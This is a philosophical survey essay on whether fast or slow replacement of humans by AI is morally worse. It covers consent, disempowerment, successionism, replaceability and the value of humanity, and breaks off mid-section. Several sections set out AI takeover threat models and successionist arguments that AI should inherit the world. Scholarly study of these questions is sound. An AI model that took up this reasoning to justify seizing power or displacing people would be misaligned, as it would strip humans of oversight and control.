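# Fast and Slow Replacement of Humans by AI: Acceptance, Objection and Consent

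## What replacement, pace and consent mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some of the work that people used to do, and researchers disagree about how far this will go. Some expect AI systems to take over most jobs. Others think they may also make the decisions that steer society, or outlast humanity. Forecasts of how long this will take range from a few years to many generations. This range raises an ethical question about speed, which two versions of one story illustrate.

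In fast replacement, AI systems displace humanity within five years. In slow replacement, they do so over three hundred years and nobody kills anyone. Each generation hands over a little more to AI systems than its parents did, has fewer children, and dies of old age. Both end with AI systems running a world without humans. What, if anything, makes fast replacement morally worse?

People alive at the start of the fast version lose their own futures, while those alive at the start of the slow one lose nothing they would have lived to see and have more time to object. But comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because only the slow one states that nobody kills anyone. "Displace" is also vague, and neither version mentions whether anybody agreed to any of it.

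### Three kinds of replacement

In role replacement, AI systems do work or make decisions that people did before, while people go on existing. Telephone switching is a well-documented example from an older technology. In the early twentieth century, young women connected American telephone calls by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T brought mechanical switches to over half of the national network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that once a city switched over, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent and stayed down. The share of young women in work did not fall, because employers wanted more typists, secretaries and restaurant staff. The people who might have become operators still worked, voted and could criticize the telephone company.

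Disempowerment means that humans lose effective influence over how society develops, whether or not they stay numerous and well off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a future in which people are prosperous and formally in charge but can no longer change anything important. In their account, a society that lets machines decide a great deal is not disempowered if it can still challenge the decisions, revise the objectives and replace the machines.

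In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. People in a town where nobody connects calls by hand can still decide what they want from their telephone service. The paper also points out that one group may be in control while another has lost it, so the phrase "humans lost control" can hide that some humans gained.

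In species replacement, humans cease to exist and artificial or heavily altered beings take their place. One example is the three-hundred-year story, and another is a population that replaces its bodies and brains part by part until no biological human remains. Whether that second population has died out or changed depends on what kind of continuity one requires. Sienicki and Sienicki class the end of *Homo sapiens* as an existential catastrophe, but concede that anyone who thinks successors can carry humanity's prospects forward would have to revise that classification.

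A person can accept one of these and reject another. Someone may welcome machines that do all the paid work and still insist that humans write the laws. Someone else may be content for a wise AI to govern but be appalled by the idea of a world without people. Successionists hold that AI systems should inherit the world from humanity, even if humans die out, but they can consistently object to AI systems that bully the humans who are still alive.

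### What people lose when they lose power

The fullest analysis of disempowerment comes from the philosopher Adam Bales. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what would follow for humans if AI systems actively seized power, and separates three losses:

- **Domination** is subjection to illegitimate power. Not all power over people qualifies. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions, with the team's consent and for the players' good, does not disempower them.
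- **Incapacitation** is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody need go hungry or take orders, but humanity has no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on how undesirable the situation is.

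He also rejects the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain is another's loss. The argument confuses two senses of power. Gaining power *over* someone always leaves that person with less, but gaining power *to* do things need not make anyone worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and everybody else gets healthier. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because it would help them achieve their goals, which concerns power to do things.

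So the argument needs further premises. AI systems might use their abilities to control people, either for their labour or to stop them interfering. This would benefit the systems only if they were strong enough to overpower humans, but not so strong that humans were useless and harmless to them, and only if force worked better than trade. Alternatively, AI systems might simply take resources that people need. In both cases, the worst outcomes are most likely if the systems have goals of enormous scope. Bales finds the existing arguments for these premises speculative.

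Role replacement, fast or slow, does not by itself amount to disempowerment, however much of it there is. Disempowerment also does not require a seizure of power. Bales mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that people deploy AI so widely that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or steer. His three losses describe the state people end up in, so they apply to this slower route too.

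In a footnote to the same paper, Bales grants that an existing mixed society in which AI systems hold most of the control might be just, if those systems have moral status and greatly outnumber humans. It does not follow that people deciding beforehand whether to create such a society should want it. So the humans at the end of the three-hundred-year story might have no complaint, even if the humans at the beginning had good reason to refuse.

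### Three components of pace

"Gradual" can mean that a change takes a long time, that it comes in small steps, or that no single generation lives through all of it. The three-hundred-year story has all three features, which makes it easy to treat them as one.

A change made of small steps can still be over quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 blog post about a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares such change to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours but you still would not want to ski down. Davidson expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, expect the large economic and social effects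 to take decades. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Davidson's concerns what AI could do and theirs concerns what happens as a result. The same small steps could happen on either schedule, with many of the same people alive at the start and the end.

A replacement can happen in large or small steps over the same total time. AT&T took almost sixty years, until 1978, to replace the manual switchboards across its whole network, but in most smaller cities engineers cut the wires from the old switchboards and connected them to the new equipment in a few minutes. The company could in principle have spent the same sixty years moving a few subscribers at a time. The sudden changes were still announced in advance. Each conversion took two or three years to prepare, and local newspapers nearly always covered it, partly because readers wanted to know what would happen to the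 operators.

Generational turnover is harder to separate from duration, because any change much longer than a human life outlasts the people who began it. But suppose medicine let people live to four hundred. The three-hundred-year handover could then follow the same steps in the same years, and the people who made the first concession would live to see the last. Anyone who judges this version differently from the original is responding to turnover alone.

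The telephone case suggests that turnover matters in practice. Women who were already operators when their city switched over were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work had more often moved to lower-paying occupations. Women who reached working age after the switch found other jobs at about the usual rate. This is good evidence that a change can hurt the people who live through it without reducing their successors' employment. It doesn't show that the successors agreed to the change, because most of the operators' jobs had gone by the time they looked for work.

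### Why slow is easily mistaken for peaceful

In stories of slow replacement, people usually hand things over willingly and without a fight, and they could take them back if they changed their minds. Someone who prefers the three-hundred-year version may be responding to any of these features and hardly at all to the pace.

Two hypothetical cases show why pace should be judged separately from consent and reversibility. In the first, AI systems take a little more control every decade for three centuries and punish anyone who objects. In the second, well-informed voters decide by referendum to hand the government to AI systems next month, for a trial year, with a reliable way to end the arrangement. It would be strange to prefer the first case because it is slower. Slow replacement is not necessarily reversible either. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route to permanent disempowerment in which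 dependence builds up without any single disaster, until no realistic way back remains.

Slow change may not stay slow. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and objects that both show society declining without meaningful opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real populations organise, resist and change their minds. Jedlička expects the path to branch, reverse or jump, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off a major upheaval before the technology arrives. The historical analogies he offers as illustrations show that peaceful decline is not the only possibility, but they do not show how likely conflict is.

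Speed still matters, because slow change often gives people time to spot mistakes, retrain, organise and call a halt. It is harder to say whether there is any reason to prefer slow replacement when fast replacement would be equally peaceful, voluntary and reversible.

### Acceptance, acquiescence and consent

Acceptance is the broad term for approving of a change or going along with it, for whatever reason and with whatever knowledge. Acquiescence is going along without objecting, perhaps because objecting looks pointless. Consent is permission that someone gives knowingly and freely when she could have refused. A traveller who uses the ticket machine because the station has closed its counter acquiesces in the closure, but she has not consented to it because nobody asked her.

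Medical ethics has worked out the idea of consent in most detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person who consents permits someone else to do something to her *under a certain description*. A patient who agrees to an examination has not agreed to an operation. For her consent to be valid, she must be competent to decide, decide voluntarily and be informed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* stresses that competence and voluntariness are not enough unless she also understands what she is authorising.

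One can add another condition, a real option to refuse. Many writers treat it as part of voluntariness, but it deserves separate treatment because slow replacement makes that option so hard to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts David Hume's classic illustration. A man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not accept the captain's authority by staying on board when his only alternative is to jump into the sea and drown.

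The conditions for consent are less strict than they sound. Bioethicists generally allow that a patient can give informed consent to a treatment with unknown side effects, as long as nobody is hiding anything. By that standard, people could consent to AI without knowing where it leads, unless someone was concealing information from them. It is less clear whether consent is voluntary when someone has no good alternatives. Some philosophers think a poor man cannot voluntarily join a risky drug trial if it is his only way to get a life-saving medicine. But the same reasoning would imply that a rich woman cannot voluntarily take an unpleasant drug when only that drug will save her, which seems wrong. It is similarly unclear whether a worker uses AI voluntarily if she would otherwise lose her job.

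It is also unclear how much consent a change to a whole society requires. In medicine, riskier and weightier decisions require stronger consent, and by that standard disempowerment and species replacement would require the strongest. Yet hardly anyone thinks a government needs every citizen's consent to change the traffic rules, even when the change affects accident rates on a large scale. Replacement by AI has stakes as high as the gravest medical decisions, but it often happens through changes that apply to everyone, as traffic rules do.

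Consent can also take different forms:

- **Express consent** is consent that someone states, in speech or in writing.
- **Tacit consent** is consent that others infer from silence or from taking part, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out her arm.
- **Hypothetical consent** is the agreement that people would give if someone asked them under suitable conditions, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

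Tacit consent matters most for slow change, and philosophers have disputed it since John Locke claimed that merely walking along a country's highways gives tacit consent to its government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* describes the main readings. John Dunn thinks Locke requires only that people be "not unwilling", while A. John Simmons argues that consent requires a deliberate choice by someone who knows she is making it. Hanna Pitkin thinks past acts of consent matter much less than they appear to, and that a government's legitimacy depends on its quality. Much everyday use of AI would count as consent under Dunn's reading, but very little would under Simmons's. Under Pitkin's, the focus would be on how well the resulting order treats people.

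### The main views and what divides them

Four views about slow replacement recur. The first is that speed makes no moral difference, because only what humanity ends up losing or gaining matters. The second is that each generation may run its own affairs and hand over to the next, so a long chain of permissible handovers is itself permissible. The third, related to the second, is that AI systems are humanity's descendants, and that much of the dread they inspire is fear of fast change. The fourth, opposing view is that slow replacement is worse, because people never get a chance to refuse it. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, adds in an interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well because they needed them.

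Part of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether people notice slow change, or whether their baseline, the past state with which they compare the present, moves along with it. If the baseline moves, we can learn little from a lack of protest. Another question is which roles people say they would let AI take over when asked directly.

A person may accept every step towards an outcome without ever agreeing to the outcome itself, and defenders of generational handover have to explain why accepting the steps is enough. They also have to decide whose consent counts when the first generation, the last and those in between might disagree, and whether the last generation's approval can make up for never having asked the first.

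## Views on which speed makes no moral difference

Two opposing groups think that the speed of replacement makes no moral difference in itself. People who want AI systems to replace humanity believe that a world of flourishing artificial beings would be better than a human one, so they think the length of the transition matters only if people suffer during it. People who want to prevent replacement, whether fast or slow, believe that the disappearance of humanity would be a terrible loss even if it took a thousand years and everyone died peacefully.

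### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction once it can build beings whose lives are much better than human lives. Shiller calls the argument simple and speculative.

Shiller's argument begins with two assumptions about technology. The first is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways they choose. Such beings could be conscious, fall in love and write novels full of self-doubt. The second is that designers could easily leave out humanity's worst traits. Evolution shaped humans for survival, not happiness, which is why people get stiff joints, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly.

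The assumption about consciousness is the more controversial one, and Shiller does not try to defend it properly. He notes only that artificial systems increasingly reproduce what neurons do. If machines built this way behaved like people, there would be considerable pressure to conclude that they had experiences too.

Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, requires people to greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause is there because of the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so they change which people are born. Someone who owes her existence to a polluting policy can't complain that it made her worse off, as long as her life is worth living. Yet most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate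 for a small gain today. Shiller argues that anyone who thinks so should also accept a duty to benefit future generations.

Shiller questions two reasons for thinking that harming future people is worse than failing to benefit them. The first is that harming them means doing something to them, while failing to benefit them means merely allowing them to have worse lives. He finds this distinction suspect in general. The second is that lowering well-being is worse than failing to raise it. But if different people will exist depending on what we choose, nobody's well-being goes up or down. We can only compare a future of happier people with a future of less happy people, and a duty to avoid the worse one looks very much like a duty to choose the better one. He adds that nearly every policy with long-run effects does some harm, so hardly any would be permissible if future harms counted and future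 benefits did not. This last argument shows that benefits must have some weight, but not that they have as much weight as harms.

Humans could live alongside their happier creations, so the argument so far does not require human extinction. Shiller's argument for extinction is that humans and artificial beings would compete for resources, and that the land, energy and raw materials that keep a human alive could do more good by supporting artificial beings. He compares the choice to that of prospective parents under Julian Savulescu's principle that they should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller sees no moral reason to prefer a biological child if the one expected to have the best life is artificial.

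This step is stronger when resources are scarcer. Shiller has Earth in mind. In the scenario from Bales where humans keep most of Earth's resources and AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way, human survival would use a tiny share of the available resources, so the case for ending it would be weaker.

### How the end would come, and what it would cost

Shiller does not want anyone to force extinction on people, and he rules out mass suicide. He suggests either generational replacement, in which people have artificial children instead of biological ones, or a gradual decline, in which each generation is much smaller than the last until humanity dies out.

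These routes could take very different amounts of time. If everyone switched to artificial children tomorrow, the last human would die in a little over a century. If every couple had one biological child, each generation would be half the size of the one before. With thirty years between generations, the population would take about 390 years to fall from 8.3 billion to one million. Shiller doesn't say which route he prefers.

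Pace matters to Shiller's argument only because he requires the burden on the living to be comparatively small, with humanity able to die out in "relative comfort". He admits that the last generation might be imagined as lonely and despairing, but he sees no reason why it has to be, since its members would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. A slow process may be easier on them, but each extra decade also uses resources on lives that Shiller considers far from optimal. So if two schedules were equally comfortable for the humans, his reasoning would favour the shorter one.

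Shiller leaves open whether people have an obligation to replace themselves, and says only that it would be the "good and decent thing" to do. He also grants that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to go on having biological children. If even one community did so, humanity would not go extinct. Shiller accepts this, and allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities for the sake of diversity. His argument therefore supports a drastic reduction in the human population better than it supports extinction.

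He thinks it will probably be easier to start from scratch than for people to improve themselves, because nobody designed human bodies for repair, and improved humans would still need farmland. He answers those who think struggle and imperfection make life worthwhile by saying that designers could give artificial beings the ideal amount of both.

Shiller concedes at the end that some will read the paper as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a proof that one of its assumptions must be false because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. These readers could deny that anyone can build artificial minds or know that they have succeeded, deny that we owe much to future generations, or hold that humans have some value that nothing else can replace. Shiller can think of only one obvious candidate for that value, naturalness, and considers it ad hoc. Most of humanity's defenders take this last option,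 and they offer better candidates than naturalness.

### The worthy successor and its following

Shiller was writing for bioethicists, but Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has brought a similar idea to people who build AI. He calls for a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to take our place. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject in New York. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and of humanity as the torch that currently carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences of bliss that humans can't imagine, we should let it.

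On this view, whether replacement is good depends on what the successor is like. An unconscious machine that took over gently across ten generations would be a disaster because consciousness would be lost, while a conscious and wise one might be a triumph even if it took over next year. Faggella also interviews researchers on his podcast, The Trajectory, and the notes to its *Robin Hanson* episode describe the series as a search for the intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

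Some successionists prefer a faster replacement. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, thinks people should help the universe towards greater intelligence by developing AI as quickly as possible, even at humanity's expense.

The idea's supporters include Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he has written that "we should not resist" succession. When the writer David A. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

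Elon Musk seems to have changed his view of replacement by AI. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of "speciesism" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) collects reactions from people who took the post as an endorsement of replacement. That is the natural reading, though the post doesn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

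It is hard to tell how many people hold this view. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, as did people from think tanks that influence American AI policy, and Samuel concludes that the view is not fringe. But a private event about worthy successors will attract people who like the idea, and the guests did not all agree. One researcher at a major AI company told Samuel it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Others hoped to merge with AI and survive in some form. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) writes as a former believer in succession and describes its advocates as a growing but still small chorus. Jan Kulveit attributes part of the idea's appeal to the relief it offers people who are building something they fear could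 end humanity.

### Are people replaceable?

Shiller and Faggella each compare a world with humans to a world with something better. An obvious objection is that this treats people as containers of happiness, so that losing one doesn't matter if another holds at least as much. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone is replaceable in this sense, mostly when discussing the killing of animals.

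Peter Singer set off the debate in 1979. He claimed that it can be permissible to painlessly kill an animal that is not self-aware, provided one also creates another animal whose life will contain at least as much good as the first had left. He later accepted that this must also apply to newborn babies. But he denied that it applies to persons, meaning self-conscious beings who can want to go on living, because the birth of somebody else does not make up for killing a person who wants to live.

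Singer was a utilitarian who thought that satisfying preferences is what matters, and that one person's preferences can outweigh another's. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why the preferences of a newly created person couldn't then outweigh those of the person who died to make room for her. Singer replied with what he called the debit view, on which creating a desire is like taking on a debt, and satisfying the desire only cancels it. Nobody makes herself thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. On this view, a new person's satisfied desires would add nothing that could compensate for the old person's death.

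Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, thinks this reply fails. If satisfying desires only gets people back to zero, then no life can be better than neutral, and any life with a frustrated desire is worse than neutral, so it would be wrong to have children. Singer tries to avoid this by adding a second kind of value, which comes from things like pleasure, love and knowledge and doesn't depend on anyone's desires. This value can justify having a child even though some of the child's desires will go unsatisfied. But McMahan argues that if it can outweigh frustrated desires when a child is born, it can also outweigh them when someone kills a person to create a happier one. Singer could avoid this conclusion by giving desires absolute priority, but then it would again be wrong to have children.

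McMahan offers a different explanation of why persons are special. The strength of someone's interest in a future benefit depends on how good the benefit would be and how closely her mind now is connected to her mind when she would receive it. Adults have memories, plans and characters that tie them to their future selves, so they have a very strong interest in staying alive. That interest nearly always outweighs the reason to create someone new. But it might not outweigh the reason to create a million new people, so McMahan also relies on a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He thinks this constraint, though not absolute, is strong enough that replacing a person is never permissible in practice.

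If AI systems killed everyone to make room for happier beings, they would violate the constraint against killing billions of times, whether they did it all at once or over three centuries. A utilitarian successionist, who recognises no such constraint, has to accept that enough happy machines would justify the killing.

McMahan's constraint and the interests he describes protect people who already exist, so they don't count against Shiller's proposal, which kills nobody and concerns who should exist next. McMahan's view on that question is closer to Shiller's than one might expect, since he believes there is a moral reason to create a better-off individual rather than a different, worse-off one, and even some reason to create a well-off individual rather than nobody. So the human species could be replaceable even if no individual person is.

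McMahan raises a problem for the claim that artificial beings would use resources more efficiently. Singer had supported replaceability with examples in which the same number of people exist whatever one chooses, and McMahan points out that conclusions from such cases don't carry over to choices that change the number. Saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 adds sixty years of good life, as does creating a new person who will live to 60, but it is difficult to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong. The number stays the same when a couple has an artificial child in place of a biological one. But when Shiller says that Earth's resources would go much further if they supported artificial beings, part of the attraction may be that there could be more of them, and he would need a separate argument for why that is good.

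### Humanity's value to itself

Sigal Samuel, who disagreed with nearly everyone at the symposium, objects in Vox to the question of whether a more valuable species should take humanity's place. She argues that things are valuable to someone, not from a cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us". Shiller would call this bias, since he compares attachment to one's species with attachment to one's race or sex. But in Samuel's view there is no neutral ranking that humans are failing to respect. Artificial beings with good lives would also be valuable to themselves, though, so her argument can't show that their lives wouldn't matter, and shows at most that humans need not step aside for them.

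Samuel does not want to keep humanity exactly as it is. She points out that farming changed the shape of human jaws, and that no one should expect people to look the same in a thousand or a million years. She complains that traditional humanism offers no good answer to what we want our species to become. The new humanism she calls for would have to set out which changes to embrace and which to refuse, and the speed of a change would not settle that.

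The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who has written two books on why the future of humanity matters to people alive now, makes the case with a thought experiment. Everyone becomes infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, but no one dies early. Scheffler expects that this would still horrify most of us, and that many would lose interest in what they were doing. There would be less point in starting a long research programme into cancer, or in reforming an institution that would soon have no members. He also argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, so anyone who values friendship, singing and jokes has reason to be dismayed that they will disappear.

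This makes Shiller's idea of a comfortable last generation less plausible, but doesn't rule it out. Artificial successors could finish the research. They might also sing and tell jokes, but whether that would console anyone depends on whether people would see it as a continuation of their own culture or as a replacement for it.

Scheffler's argument also depends on how soon humanity will end. Everybody knows that it will end eventually, if only because the sun will, but he acknowledges that almost nobody despairs over this. The dread he describes is a response to an end that is fairly near, so people at the start of a three-hundred-year replacement might feel little of it. Their calm would be relevant to how much the replacement harms them, but it wouldn't make the eventual loss of singing and friendship any smaller.

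Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake. He contrasts this with the idea that we should preserve humanity to produce as many happy lives as possible. In the same way, a person can want Welsh to survive without wanting as many Welsh speakers as possible, and would not feel better about its death on hearing that a more expressive language had replaced it.

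This is the kind of irreplaceable value that Shiller said he had trouble finding. His small communities of remaining humans are a partial answer, since they would keep the species in existence. But if they survived only because AI systems found them interesting, they would be like giant pandas. Someone who values humanity for its ability to reason, create and govern itself would hardly consider it preserved.

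Pope Leo XIV defends humanity on religious grounds. In May 2026 he presented the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, the Catholic Church's main statement on AI. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places it in a tradition that attributes a unique dignity to human beings as finite creatures made in the image of God. Leo urges people to be humble, and thinks that anyone who hopes to rise above the human condition should look to faith and not to worldly projects. He compares the ambition to overcome human limits to the serpent's promise to Eve that "ye shall be as gods".

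Shiller treats ageing and death as design flaws that make human lives worth less than the alternative. Leo thinks that human dignity belongs to limited creatures and does not depend on how their lives compare with others', so the happiness of machines could not outweigh it. If he is right, Shiller's argument fails at the start, and replacing humans gradually would make no moral difference. Samuel also opposes replacement but finds Leo's answer inadequate, because the "duty to remain profoundly human" assumes that being human is something fixed.

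### Whether becoming posthuman counts as extinction

Many people who hope for radical change say they want to improve humanity, not let it die out. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, thinks that improving humanity in the way they hope to would often mean its extinction.

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel was asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for a long time, eventually said yes, and then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies. Whether he wants humanity to survive depends on what "humanity" means. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), Torres explains that most people understand human extinction as the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*.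 Many futurists, however, define humanity to include any successors we might have, even entirely non-biological ones, and some add that the successors must have a moral status comparable to ours. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear next century without human extinction having occurred, as long as such successors remained. Someone can therefore say they oppose human extinction while working towards the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*.

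In one scenario Torres describes in Salon (2023), genetic engineering produces a new species within one or two generations, perhaps with brains connected to the internet and bodies that never age. Another involves uploading human minds to computers. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* describes uploaded people as software without bodies, able to share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between individuals blur. The article argues that they would be so unlike us that we would classify them as a new species.

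Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the word "successionism" because it covers only people who want separate AI systems to displace humanity, and leaves out those who want to become the replacement themselves. Some people in the second group hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, on which posthumans and ordinary humans would live side by side. Torres considers this totally implausible, arguing that ordinary humans wouldn't last long because they would have nothing to offer and would be using up resources that posthumans wanted.

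This repeats Shiller's point about resources, but as a warning. Torres is right that a broad definition of "human" can hide the end of the species, but the prediction that coexistence must fail is less secure. As Bales argued about AI systems, stronger parties don't always gain by taking what weaker ones have. Posthumans who started out as people might also care about their human relatives.

Gradual change also poses a difficulty for Torres's position. If people altered themselves a little in each generation for ten thousand years, their descendants might be as strange as uploaded minds, yet there would be no identifiable last human generation. Ordinary evolution could do the same over a longer period, and few people would call that a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that engineered change ends humanity but natural change does not must base that distinction on something other than how different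 the descendants are from present humans.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. The difference resembles that between dying and being dead. Suppose two people agree that it would be bad if a pandemic killed everyone. One means that billions would suffer and lose the rest of their lives. The other agrees, but thinks it would be even worse that no one would live after them.

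The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because only the second eliminates all future people. According to Torres, those who care only about Going Extinct think a catastrophe gets worse with each death and stops getting worse after the last one, while those who agree with Parfit think it becomes much worse when the last person dies.

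A slow and voluntary end removes what is wrong with the process of Going Extinct, because no one dies early or acts under compulsion. Some philosophers think nothing else about extinction would be wrong. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the people alive at the time. Torres, with some qualifications, also thinks the process is what makes extinction bad. Torres's objection to technology companies' plans is therefore strongest where people are unwilling. Torres insists that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people are unwilling, though that number is rhetoric and not a survey result. If everybody did choose not to have children, Torres would have little to object to.

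Being Extinct is the same state however humanity gets there. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with one person choosing celibacy, but he thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone did. Pace matters little on his view. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity survived for another ten million years. A sudden extinction would kill about eight billion people, less than 0.002 percent of that number. A slow extinction would spare those eight billion and allow some further generations to be born. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, three hundred years would add 39 billion people, which is still less than 0.01 percent of Sagan's total.

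That calculation assumes that nobody takes humanity's place. If the amount of future well-being is what matters, artificial beings with good lives could supply it, and a follower of Sidgwick might not object to replacement. He would mainly need to know whether the successors were conscious. If they felt nothing, a peaceful handover would be as complete a loss as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Even committed successionists therefore have a practical reason to go slowly, at least until someone can tell whether an AI system has experiences. Once they were confident that the successors would be conscious, they would no longer have that reason, and Shiller's concern about using resources on worse lives would give them a reason to speed up.

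Frick and Leo can't accept this trade because the value they see in humanity is not a quantity that successors could make up. They can agree that slow replacement is better than fast, since it lets living people finish their lives instead of killing them, but they would still deny that this makes the loss of humanity acceptable.

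## The view that each generation may hand over to the next

Humanity has always been changing slowly, and few people regret it. Some opponents of replacement by AI therefore accept change that is slow enough and comes about in the right way. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery does so in *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), an essay on the online forum LessWrong.

Panickssery agrees with successionists that it would be hard to defend a theory of value on which only biological humans count, and if human extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. She objects to choosing such a successor because she prefers her own kind, which she compares to preferring her family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same way about humanity. But she would accept extremely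 gradual change, as long as each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it, and no one is replaced at any particular instant.

The case for this exception starts from ordinary family life. Parents expect their children to disagree with them and their great-grandchildren to live in ways they would find strange, and they have children anyway. If humans turned into something else this way, every generation would live out its life, raise successors it recognised as its own, and leave them free to do the same. Anyone who wanted to ban the process would have to say which generation should have stopped, and the ban would bind all later people to one generation's idea of what a human is. On this view, beings quite unlike us could replace us without anyone along the way having a complaint.

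### Chimps and llamas

Panickssery explains her exception with two histories. In one, chimps evolve into humans. (Humans and chimps actually share an ancestor that lived six or seven million years ago, but this doesn't affect her argument.) In the other, chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. Both histories end with intelligent beings in charge. Panickssery is not equally happy with the two, although someone who cares only about how good the resulting lives are should be.

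The llama history differs from the other one in several ways. The llamas are not the chimps' offspring. They sterilise the chimps, who presumably never asked for it. And no more chimps can be born after a certain date, so we can say when the replacement happened. We can find out which of these differences matters by changing them one at a time.

Suppose the chimps admire the llamas and, without being sterilised, each generation of chimps freely chooses to have fewer young until no chimps are left. This is Shiller's gradual decline, with llamas in place of artificial beings. Every generation endorses what is happening and the replacement doesn't occur at any one instant, but the chimps still die out and leave the planet to the llamas' descendants. Panickssery rejects the idea that we should choose extinction because a successor would be better, so she would presumably reject this too.

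If chimps gave birth to humans in a single generation, the humans would be the chimps' own children, but their parents could hardly understand them, and one could name the year in which humans replaced chimps. Panickssery's wording excludes this case. Torres describes a similar case, in which genetic engineering produces a new species within one or two generations.

Endorsement can't be necessary in every case, because Panickssery treats the evolution of humans from apes as a model of acceptable change, and those apes endorsed nothing. They had no idea that their descendants would be any different. The willing chimps suggest that endorsement isn't sufficient either. It makes more sense as a safeguard for creatures who can foresee what they are doing and might do it badly.

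The remaining possibility is that descent and small steps matter in combination. The three-hundred-year handover has small steps but seems to lack descent. It is also very short by evolutionary standards. At 25 years per generation, it lasts twelve generations, compared with about 260,000 in six and a half million years. On Panickssery's view, it looks like a slower version of the llama history.

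### A faster evolution and a longer life

Some people have argued to Panickssery that if she accepts chimps evolving into humans, she should accept an accurate simulation of the same kind of process run at enormous speed. In this scenario, she and her family upload their minds to a computer, which simulates their lives and their descendants' evolution, and the remote descendants then come out and repopulate the world.

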